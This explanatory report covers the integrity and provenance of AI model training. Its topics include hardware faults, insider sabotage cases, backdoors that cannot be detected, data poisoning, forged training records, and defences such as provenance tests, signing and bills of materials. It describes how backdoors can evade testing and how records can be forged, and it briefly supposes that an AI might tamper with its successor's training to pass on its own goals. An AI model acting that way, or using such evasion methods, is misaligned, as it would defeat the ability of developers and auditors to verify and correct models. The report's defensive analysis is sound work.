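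Chips sometimes compute wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. Healthy machines gave identical results in this setup, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. During pretraining, the loss was nearly the same on both machines in each pair, but the weights gradually moved apart. One faulty machine matched its healthy counterpart until step 450 and then began to drift.

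Most of this drift did little harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the faulty machines, the resulting models' answers usually differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than if the data had been shuffled differently. In one run, however, the loss jumped shortly before the end, and the resulting model scored 0% on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

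In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors at different points in two small models to see which had lasting effects. Errors in the values that determine how much weight attention gives each earlier token hardly changed the loss at the time but had the largest effect on the final loss. Most other errors in computing the model's output caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. A system that repeats the attention calculations and monitors the other calculations increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

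### Substituted models

A saboteur can also wait until training is over and replace the trained model. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such a swap than about direct edits to the weights. They argue that zeroed weights leave an obvious pattern, and that adding random noise makes the loss jump above the values logged at earlier checkpoints. A separately trained poisoned model, however, can have a normal loss.

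Their argument holds for crude edits but is weaker for small ones, because the weights on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines changed considerably while the loss stayed almost the same.

### The ByteDance case and a criminal conviction

The intern ByteDance dismissed in 2024 is Tian Keyu, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). A court has since ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and a public apology. The company's appeal was pending in mid-October 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the ruling and that Tian admitted in an interview to shutting down another intern's program. Some interference is therefore well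 established, but its extent is disputed.

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days because that intern was taking resources from colleagues and stopping their programs. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

On the day the podcast appeared, former colleagues published a very different account under their own names, which Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarizes. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance had stated, and continued until the end of July. They allege that Tian first targeted LlamaGen, a research project on image generation, by adding noise to the weights of a text encoder that the training depended on. In the second target, a larger video-generation project called Goku,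 they say he made updates raise the loss instead of lowering it, and doubled the step size while the logs showed normal values. He also allegedly replaced the fixed shuffling seed with the current time so that nobody could repeat a failed run.

Changes like these would be hard to tell from ordinary faults, because when only a few machines misbehave, the cause may be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. By the colleagues' account, the team discovered the sabotage by chance on 30 July, when someone noticed altered data-loading code on one machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious files in Tian's personal directory. Anonymous posts in 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), had already claimed that the intern sat in on meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. The colleagues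 also wrote that Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to find the fault.

They also allege that Tian had his team test PixArt, an existing open-source image generator, while presenting it as the result of his own project, which used more than a thousand GPUs. They say the system quietly added the word "City" to every prompt so that a colleague who tried the same prompt on PixArt would not get a matching picture.

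ifeng checked the signatories' backgrounds and found that they had worked at ByteDance, two of them as joint first authors on Goku. This supports their identity and their access to the facts, but it doesn't confirm the allegations. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) is highly critical of Tian, and argues that a protest against hoarded computing power makes little sense for LlamaGen, which used fewer than 100 GPUs. The same article cautions that the technical timeline comes from one side and that Tian had not responded to it.

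In another Chinese case, an engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system and was ordered to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) called it Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. A conviction is stronger evidence than a disputed allegation, but this offence covers many kinds of damage, so the verdict alone doesn't establish that Wang altered a training run.

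### Who might do it

Tampering by insiders is the best documented, through Tian's admission and Wang's conviction. There is some evidence that outsiders have planted text, although the DeepSeek case depends largely on the account of the person who did it. The argument that states, dishonest providers or AI systems might corrupt a run rests on motive and opportunity.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless consider states the most likely attackers. They point out that states have sabotaged nuclear programs and industrial control systems before, and that intelligence services can recruit employees. They think insiders and terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, but that terrorists would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. They expect criminals to prefer ransomware and theft, which pay better.

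The small number of known cases is weak evidence against this ranking. Tian's colleagues caught him, and Pliny publicized his own work. A competent intelligence service would try to avoid both detection and publicity.

Companies that train models for clients have the most ordinary motive, the cost savings that Su and colleagues warn about.

An AI system might tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models they knew probably lacked the necessary abilities, but expected this to change soon. Models already have the opportunity, because AI companies use them to write code and want them to take over AI research too. A model that writes training code has all the access that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack requires.

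### Which conditions each case breaks

Most of these attacks make an update depart from the declared rule or batch, which breaks the second of the five conditions. Except where noted, the table covers runs in which the trainer declared everything honestly beforehand.

| What happens | Condition broken |
|---|---|
| The trainer reports one batch and uses another | Each update follows the specification |
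| Somebody changes the loss code after the trainer has declared it | Each update follows the specification |
| Somebody reorders or swaps examples | Each update follows the specification |
| A chip makes an error, or a malicious compiler changes the training program | Each update follows the specification |
| Somebody edits the weights between two updates | Each update starts where the last one ended |
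| Somebody delivers a different model | The released weights are the final weights |
| The declared code already contains a backdoor | None |
| The declared public data already contains poison | None |

The interference Tian admits to may not break any of the conditions either. Stopping a job wastes time and computing power, but if the team restarts it from the correct state, the run still ends with the weights it should have had. The changes his former colleagues describe would break the second condition, and a swapped model would break the fourth if he had released it as the product of the run.

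A training run can meet all five conditions even if its declared public data contains poison. Recomputing every update for Souly and colleagues' largest models would only confirm that training used exactly the declared 260 billion tokens, including the 250 poisoned documents.

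## Why is testing the finished model not enough?

Recomputing a run doesn't reveal whether its declared data was poisoned, so somebody also has to examine the data or the finished model. The model's history matters mainly because tests of the finished model aren't reliable enough. An attacker can build some backdoors that no practical test finds, and a model's weights don't uniquely identify the data that produced them.

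### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it kept back and finds it accurate. But the company holds a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank's test cases will almost never contain such an alteration by chance.

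The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns an ordinary classifier, and the dishonest one returns a classifier with a backdoor, plus the key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell which procedure produced a classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

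Suppose first that the bank can run the classifier but can't look inside it. The company can then use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. It adds a small component that treats each input as a message followed by a signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer, and otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. Finding a triggering input without the key would require forging a signature, so more testing doesn't help as long as secure signatures exist. A bank that could read the weights might still notice the extra component.

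Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, for a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but only for some simple networks. The main example is a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret key k and draws the vectors so that every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign, so a term of 0.8 becomes roughly −0.8. The total therefore flips too, and a rejection becomes an approval. To anyone without k, the vectors look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart efficiently would require solving certain lattice problems, which concern high-dimensional grids of points and which Goldwasser and colleagues assume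 to be hard.

In this attack, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier who recomputed every update from the declared starting point would find nothing wrong. The history therefore has to include where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

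These results do not prove that somebody could hide such a backdoor in a current large language model. The stronger result covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random part stays fixed during training, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the layers of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a similar backdoor would survive ordinary training.

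The signature backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that its gradient is zero for every loss function and fine-tuning changes nothing. A client who noticed this would have good reason to be suspicious, because fine-tuning normally changes a model.

A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

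### What testing does catch

The strongest objection to these theorems is that they assume more control than most attackers have. Someone who plants text on a public website can't choose a developer's random numbers or add a signature checker to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable. Banerjee and Aarne add that ordinary evaluations fairly easily catch some kinds of tampering, such as those that cause a general loss of ability or a consistent political bias.

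*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for optimism. An attacker who only labels training examples relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. The backdoor works only if the model can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it in the same way.

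To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed hostile reply to some lists of 16 numbers and not to others. Under an easy rule, the reply depended on the number at one secret position. After training on 10,000 trigger lists, the backdoored models responded correctly to between 86% and 94% of new lists. Models that the defender trained to recognize the triggers scored between 85% and 93%. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both kinds of model scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorized many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

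The defender in this experiment had thousands of correctly labelled triggers, which are hard to get in practice, so Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model. This defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them using the model's replies. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten it failed in most runs.

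Even this defender knew which hostile reply to look for. Real developers may not know what an attacker wants or which conditions to test. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor in a coding assistant that activates only when it detects both signs of American software and the name of a particular company, so that it stays inactive during the developer's own tests. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or choose the training program's random numbers, and a dishonest trainer can do either.

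Testing a finished model for backdoors is worthwhile because finding one is strong evidence that something went wrong. If the tests find nothing, that is fairly good evidence against crude poisoning by outsiders, but much weaker evidence against tampering by the people who ran the training.

### Different data, same weights

Even a perfect test of behaviour would not show which data went into the model. In the toy run, the data 4, 2, 6 and the data 4, 4, 5 both produce a final weight of 4. Checkpoints would show which of the two the trainer used, because the weight after the second update is 2 with the first dataset and 3 with the second.

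When training uses batches, even a complete set of checkpoints may not be enough to show which data was used. A batch of 4 and 6 moves the toy weight from 0 to 2.5, and so does a batch of 3 and 7. A trainer who used 4 and 6 can therefore record 3 and 7 without changing any weights, and a verifier who recomputes the update will get 2.5 and accept the false record.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. They were studying requests to remove a person's data from a model. Retraining without the data is expensive. A dishonest developer can instead take the old training record, replace every batch that contains the data with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect, and present the result as proof of retraining.

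Real batches rarely match exactly, but large ones come close. Suppose the verifier accepts an update when the recorded and recomputed weights differ by no more than a tolerance. Let σ² be the variance of the update that a single example produces, added up over all the weights. Averaging over b examples reduces it to σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(the batch's update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

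If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, a batch of 1,000 examples has at least a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of the mean. Two batches that are both this close to the mean are within 0.2 of each other, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no tolerance above zero rules out forging in general, because a trainer can use larger batches and collect more data.

One experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For an update that had used a particular image, the researchers drew many random batches without that image and kept the one that most closely reproduced the update's result. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about one millionth. When the researchers drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the roughly 60,000 images, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth.

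Forging is harder than this suggests, because the trainer has to replace the image every time it occurs. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), forging is easier at some points in training than at others. An image that the model already handles well has a tiny gradient and is easy to replace, while one with a high loss may have no close substitute. A verifier who can require the trainer to reproduce the training result bit for bit would also reject most forgeries. Thudi and colleagues assume a verifier can't do this, because different hardware rounds differently. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known ways of forging, but these may not stop new ones.

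Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a dishonest trainer can also invent a history in much cruder ways, such as claiming that the finished weights were the random starting weights. Someone who steals a model also has a reason to forge its training record, because some schemes treat a valid record as proof of ownership. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that researchers had already defeated the schemes based on recomputation. Chang and colleagues themselves defeated a scheme that looks only for statistical patterns in the checkpoints.

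A developer therefore can't prove that it left out someone's medical records by showing weights or checkpoints that could have arisen without them. It also can't prove this way that it used a particular safety dataset, since other data might have produced the same updates. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure itself. If the developer commits to the batches before training, forging becomes much harder, because it would have to choose the substitute batches before knowing the weights they must act on.

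### What checkpoints reveal about the data

Most trainers don't forge anything, and their models often bear traces of the training data. Membership inference looks for these traces by testing whether a model handles a text better than it would if the text had not been in its training data. It often works poorly on large language models. *Position* (2026) cites a study in which such tests barely beat guessing on Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. One reason is that the models were trained on a huge amount of text and went through it little more than once.

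A high score on a membership inference test doesn't prove that a text was in the training data, because *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that a near copy can produce the same result. An outsider can also plant text that makes the test give a wrong answer, according to *What Really is a Member?* (2025). Nor does a low score prove that the text was absent, as *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns about image generators. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that inspecting the weights directly can't in practice settle whether a large model has memorized its data.

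Checkpoints from during the run are more informative, because a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this by

memorization of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. On average, memorization of the texts used between two checkpoints was highest at the second checkpoint and then faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones.

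A verifier who has the checkpoints and the declared data knows where to look for this jump. Checking 1% of the texts in each stretch, along with the data order, takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. The check exposed checkpoints that a trainer had faked by interpolating between two real ones. It also revealed where a record switched from one run to another, because the model had not memorized the texts that supposedly came before. It flagged runs that had skipped 5% of the declared data in a stretch, though a verifier would need to recompute that stretch to be sure.

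Choi and colleagues also tested undeclared additions to one stretch of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code from GitHub. The memorization check showed no difference, because a verifier can test only the texts she knows about. The additions did cause an unusually large change in the weights between checkpoints, and recomputing the stretch confirmed that something was wrong. But Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape these checks, and that the method can't yet detect small additions such as backdoors. Liu and Sharma likewise object that a model can show the expected memorization of every declared text and still have trained on poisoned data.

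To prevent forging, Choi and colleagues tie the order of the data to its content. The trainer hashes every example and computes the seed as

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where r is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later replaces one example, the seed changes, and the new dataset would have required a completely different order, which the checkpoints don't match. In the toy run a trainer could try values of r until the order came out as wanted, because three numbers have only six orders. With millions of examples, the four billion or so possible values of r cover a negligible share of the orders. This would also make Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on the random numbers much harder. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before the run starts.

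### Tests of descent

Tests can be very reliable at showing whether one model comes from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models tend to remember later training examples better. With the data 6, 4, 2, the toy run ends at 2.75, and the losses fall from about 5.28 on the first number to 0.78 on the second and 0.28 on the third. This pattern doesn't appear with 4, 2, 6, so three examples prove little, but it becomes clear over hundreds of thousands.

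The original developer takes a large sample of its training texts and measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each one. It then computes the correlation between these likelihoods and the order of the texts in training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, any correlation for an unrelated model should be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance.

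Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in a hundred million or lower. When they tested models on the data those models were trained on, the correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so strong evidence requires many texts. To run the test, the developer needs only the suspect model's answers and the original data order. An outside verifier would also need at least part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

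If both sets of weights are available, the verifier doesn't need the data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the models' hidden units, the intermediate values inside each layer. Renumbering these units, along with their weights, doesn't change a model's answers, so two models that started from different random weights have unrelated numberings. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's numbering. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their numbers match.

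Zhu and colleagues' first test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. The developers of one of these models had started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens. A dishonest developer could defeat the test by renumbering the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that compares two parts of each layer that have to be renumbered together. The second test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

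A test that gives a p-value would have helped in the dispute over Upstage's model. The accuser's similarity figure means little unless one knows how similar unrelated models usually are. A p-value is the probability that unrelated models would be at least as similar as the two in question.

However, Zhu and colleagues test only whether two models share starting weights. They count two models as independent even if both were trained on the same data, or if one was trained on the other's answers. A model can also descend from a trusted model and still have been fine-tuned on any amount of poisoned data.

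All of these methods check for traces of a specific candidate, such as a text, a dataset or a parent model. They can therefore support a claim that the trainer used that candidate. Supporting a claim that the trainer used nothing else takes evidence about the whole run, because that claim also covers texts the verifier has never thought of.

### Finding affected models and recalling them

A good record of how each model was made is useful even when nobody suspects the trainer. Problems in data are often discovered after release, when other people may already have built on the model. Llemma, one of the models in Zhu and colleagues' collection, comes from Code Llama, which comes from Llama 2. If someone discovered poisoned text in Llama 2's training data, all three would need checking, even though Llemma's developers might never have seen the text. With linked records, a search can find the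 descendants, whereas statistical tests have to compare the models pair by pair and can't inspect models whose owners refuse access.

The developer then has to decide which versions to withdraw. If the bad data entered late in the run, the developer can restart from an earlier checkpoint. For example, if poison had entered Open-1B's training at update 60,050, Gensyn could restart from the checkpoint at update 60,000 and repeat roughly the last quarter of the updates. But if the poisoned documents were scattered through the run, the first would probably appear near the beginning, and Gensyn would have to repeat almost all of the training.

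Recalling a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes subtle security flaws for nine months before its developer discovers that someone has compromised it. In their scenario, companies and governments end up rewriting years of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Training records could help limit the search to code from affected versions of the model, but only if users also had records of which version wrote which code.

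### Assigning responsibility and checking research claims

Records also help to establish who is responsible. If a hospital's fine-tuned model has a backdoor, it may come from the original model, the hospital's own data or the company that ran the fine-tuning. A signed hash of the starting weights records what the original developer delivered, a cryptographic commitment does the same for the data, and recomputing the updates shows whether the company followed the agreed procedure. Without these records, each party can blame the others. Access logs can also help identify who is responsible within a company. ByteDance's login records, for example, narrowed the search to two people.

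Readers of research papers usually have to trust the description of the training. Liu and Sharma note that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions this year, and that repeating a single pretraining run costs too much for most reviewers. A better score may come from a new method, from undeclared extra data or from test questions that got into the training set. A checkable record of the training would let reviewers tell these explanations apart without repeating the whole run.

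Honest mistakes matter too. The Pythia family includes pairs of models meant to differ in whether the developers removed duplicate texts from the training data. While trying out their descent test, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that one widely used model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, had trained on the version with duplicates. If so, researchers who used that pair to study the effect of removing duplicates were comparing two models trained on the same data.

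## How is a model version traced back to its data and code?

If pythia-2.8b-deduped had come with a reliable record of the data its training job read, nobody would need a statistical test to identify the dataset. With such a record, a verifier can trace a model file back to the job that produced it, then to the job's code, settings and data, and finally to where the data came from. Software companies already keep records like this, and AI developers have begun to adapt the practice.

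### An example record

Suppose a company releases the toy model that it trained on 4, 2 and 6. The record could look like this, with each SHA-256 hash cut to its first eight characters:

| Entry | Content | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | toy-model 1.0, file 4b227777 | Publishing team |
| Training job | Job 17: started from weights 5feceb66, used the code, image, settings and dataset below, produced 4b227777 | Training service |
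| Settings | Learning rate 0.5, three updates | Training service |
| Code | Halfway rule, version 3, approved by two engineers | Code repository |
| Software image | Image 12, with a list of its libraries | Build service |
| Dataset | 4b227777, d4735e3a, e7f6c011, in that order | Data team |
| Data source | Bought from a supplier on 3 March | Data team |

A verifier hashes the weight file and gets 4b227777, which matches the publishing team's entry. She then finds that job 17 has the same output and follows its references to the remaining entries. The first item in the dataset has the same hash as the final weights because both files contain only the character 4. A hash identifies a file's content but not how the file was used, so the record has to state each file's role.

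Each signature supports only part of the story:

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing team | The company released this file, and it hasn't changed since | How anyone trained it |
| Training service | The service reported this job, with these inputs and this output | Whether the job also read something else |
| Code repository | This is the version the engineers approved | Whether they overlooked a backdoor |
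| Build service | The image hasn't changed since the service built it | Whether its libraries are safe |
| Data team | The team listed these items and this source | Whether the items contain poison, and whether the supplier described them correctly |

The software image takes up one line in the record but can contain a very large amount of code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that companies use to collect data, train models and run them. With their dependencies, these projects contain 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Many teams start from the same ready-made images, such as NVIDIA's, and when NVIDIA updates one, the environment changes for every job that inherits from it. A record therefore needs the image's hash, because the content can change while the name stays the same.

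### Signing the model files

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a signing format that prevents this, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends it.

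The signing program hashes every file, writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the same method works for any model format. To check a model, the user's program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It can divide very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. NVIDIA has used this method since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

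An insider who can reach the weights between the end of training and their publication can replace them before anyone signs them. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the weights as soon as training finishes and again at publication. Users should check the signature again just before they load the model.

Developers can also sign checkpoints while the run is in progress. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for long jobs on shared machines, because an attacker could otherwise interrupt a job and make it resume from a corrupted checkpoint. But Google's signing library left this option off by default in 2024, because checkpoints can be huge and signing them can delay training.

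A signed manifest supports the claim that a model file is the one a named party signed, which the Coalition for Secure AI calls an integrity claim. A provenance claim states that a certain process made the model from certain inputs, and a property claim states something about the result, such as a test score. All three take the form "as attested by identity A", so users have to decide which identities they trust for which claims. When the coalition published its paper, the OpenSSF library could sign models but did not yet support signed provenance.

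### Linking one step to the next

In-toto, an open framework for software, connects the steps of a process. Whoever carries out a step signs a file called a link, which lists the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a plan called a layout, which lists the required steps, who may sign each one, and which outputs must become inputs to which later steps.

For example, the data team might receive the items 4, 2, 6 and 1,000 and remove 1,000 as an error. The link for this step lists 4, 2 and 6 as outputs, and the layout requires the training job to use exactly those items. If somebody changes the 6 to a 5 before training starts, the check fails because the training link contains the hash of 5 (ef2d127d) where the cleaning link has the hash of 6 (e7f6c011).

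This is the same continuity that integrity requires between updates, but between larger steps of the process. However, a link normally covers the whole training job as one step, so if somebody edits the weights halfway through, the inputs and output still match their hashes and checking them doesn't reveal the edit.

A link is also only as reliable as the system that wrote it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a standard that grades the systems that build software:

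- Level 1 requires a document that describes how the system built the software.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign this document.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

SLSA grew out of a Google system that stops any employee from changing production software alone. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, SLSA's higher levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training takes a long time, uses a lot of resources and is hard to isolate.

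They describe three ways to find out what a training job actually read:

- The data-loading and checkpoint libraries can log every dataset and model they open, but they miss files that a program opens by another route.
- The storage system can log every file access, but it is often hard to work out which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.
- A sandbox can block all files except those on a declared list and record the ones the job uses. This only works across a company if the company makes every job run in one.

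Where the log comes from matters most when the threat is an insider. In the ByteDance case, former colleagues reported finding altered data-loading code. Someone who can alter that code can probably also alter what it logs, so a log from the storage system or a sandbox is better evidence.

### Public logs

A company can sign more than one version of a record. It could put an old date on a new version, or give a regulator one version and a customer another. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list that accepts new entries, and nobody can remove or alter an old entry without being detected.

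The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Suppose the log had two entries yesterday, with root AB, and has four today, with root H(AB, CD). The operator sends out CD, and anyone who kept AB can hash the two together and compare the result with today's root. The comparison fails if the operator has altered either of the old entries. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so users have to compare the roots they receive with one another.

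Sigstore, a free signing service, combines such a log with keys that expire shortly after use. The log shows that the signing took place while the key was valid, and a company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it never made. Developers also have no long-term key to protect. Hugging Face already offered signing with long-term keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few developers used it, probably because managing the keys was laborious and error-prone.

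Some tools log the training record as well as the model. *Training Provenance*, documentation from ar.io, describes an add-on for MLflow, a program for tracking training runs. The add-on signs a short commitment to the record and places only that commitment on a public ledger. Anyone with access to the MLflow record can later check whether it still matches what the developer recorded when training finished.

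A log entry made at the end of training can't show that the trainer fixed the specification beforehand. To show that, the trainer would have to log the specification before the first update. If the log also included abandoned runs, it could serve as the register of attempts that Liu and Sharma propose.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. If someone discovers a security flaw in a library, companies can use it to find the affected products. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets, starting weights and training settings. CycloneDX and SPDX, the main formats for software, now have fields for these, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a format originally meant for detecting altered photos and videos.

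Developers have so far mostly documented their models in model cards, which they write by hand and nobody else has to check. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training service that generates the bill of materials itself. The user uploads a model, a dataset and settings, but can't run their own code. The service trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto link, and produces a signed CycloneDX record.

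They tested it with small TensorFlow jobs on a computer with one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3060. Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231 seconds. This added about 3% to the training time of the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to that of the longest. The records were also small compared with the models and datasets.

Hashing a file requires reading all of it, and it is unclear how this overhead would grow for a large language model, but a rough calculation suggests it would be manageable. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would take about 27 minutes to hash Open-1B's 400 billion tokens, at four bytes each. A petabyte would take one core nearly 12 days, but developers can divide the work among many cores.

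The service's restrictions are a bigger obstacle. It accepts only classification and regression on tables and images, and users can't run their own code on its machines because they might bypass or falsify the record. But developers of large models constantly write new training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the service as a neutral observer and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, but a developer that trains on its own machines would be observing itself. The service also doesn't check the quality or purpose of the data, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format gets a correct record.

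*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general design and a set of tools. Its format has separate objects for datasets, collections of datasets, training code, configurations, weights and the systems that run the finished model. Each object has its own signature and links to the others. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, a search can follow these links to every model trained with it. The paper compares the design with other formats on four tasks, but reports no trained model and no measured overhead.

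They argue that CycloneDX and SPDX do not tie a model cryptographically to its data, but AIBoMGen shows that developers can add hashes and signatures to a CycloneDX record. They also list detecting poisoned data as a use of their own design, but it can detect only changes made after the data team signed the dataset.

For datasets of a petabyte or more, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the blocks. That would save time but weaken the protection. If 1% of the blocks are signed, an attacker who changes one block at random has a 99% chance of picking an unsigned one. It would be safer to hash every block once and let later verifiers check samples against the signed root.

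Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, aims to give dataset and model producers a common place to publish their records. It became a top-level project in August 2026 (Apache Software Foundation, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, 2026). *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two types of record. A dataset record contains the data's origin, licence and chain of custody, and the project tried it out on DFM Mímir, a Danish training corpus. A model record refers to these dataset records and gives the number of tokens from each. The producer has to mark the list of datasets as complete, partial or undisclosed. The project has also published a sample that shows how a model's record is created.

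Nierbeck and Goodyear state that Sourcelume does not determine whether a producer's claims are true, but publishing claims in a common format makes some errors easier to find. If a model record lists 10 billion tokens from a dataset that contains only 6 billion, the trainer may have used some texts twice, or the record may be wrong. Other people can notice the mismatch and ask the trainer to explain it.

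A tiny model is much easier to trace than a commercial one. Nierbeck and Goodyear note that developers assemble training data from dozens or hundreds of sources. They cite a 2024 audit in which more than 70% of entries on popular dataset sites lacked licence information.

### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed models

When somebody modifies a model, the chain continues if the new record contains the hash of the old weights and describes the change. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining. What the new record needs depends on the change:

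| Change | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent model, the new data, the code and the settings |
| LoRA fine-tuning | The same, with the exact base model to which the added weights belong |
| Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one | The larger model and the answers it gave |
| Merging, which combines the weights of several models | Every parent model and the share of each |
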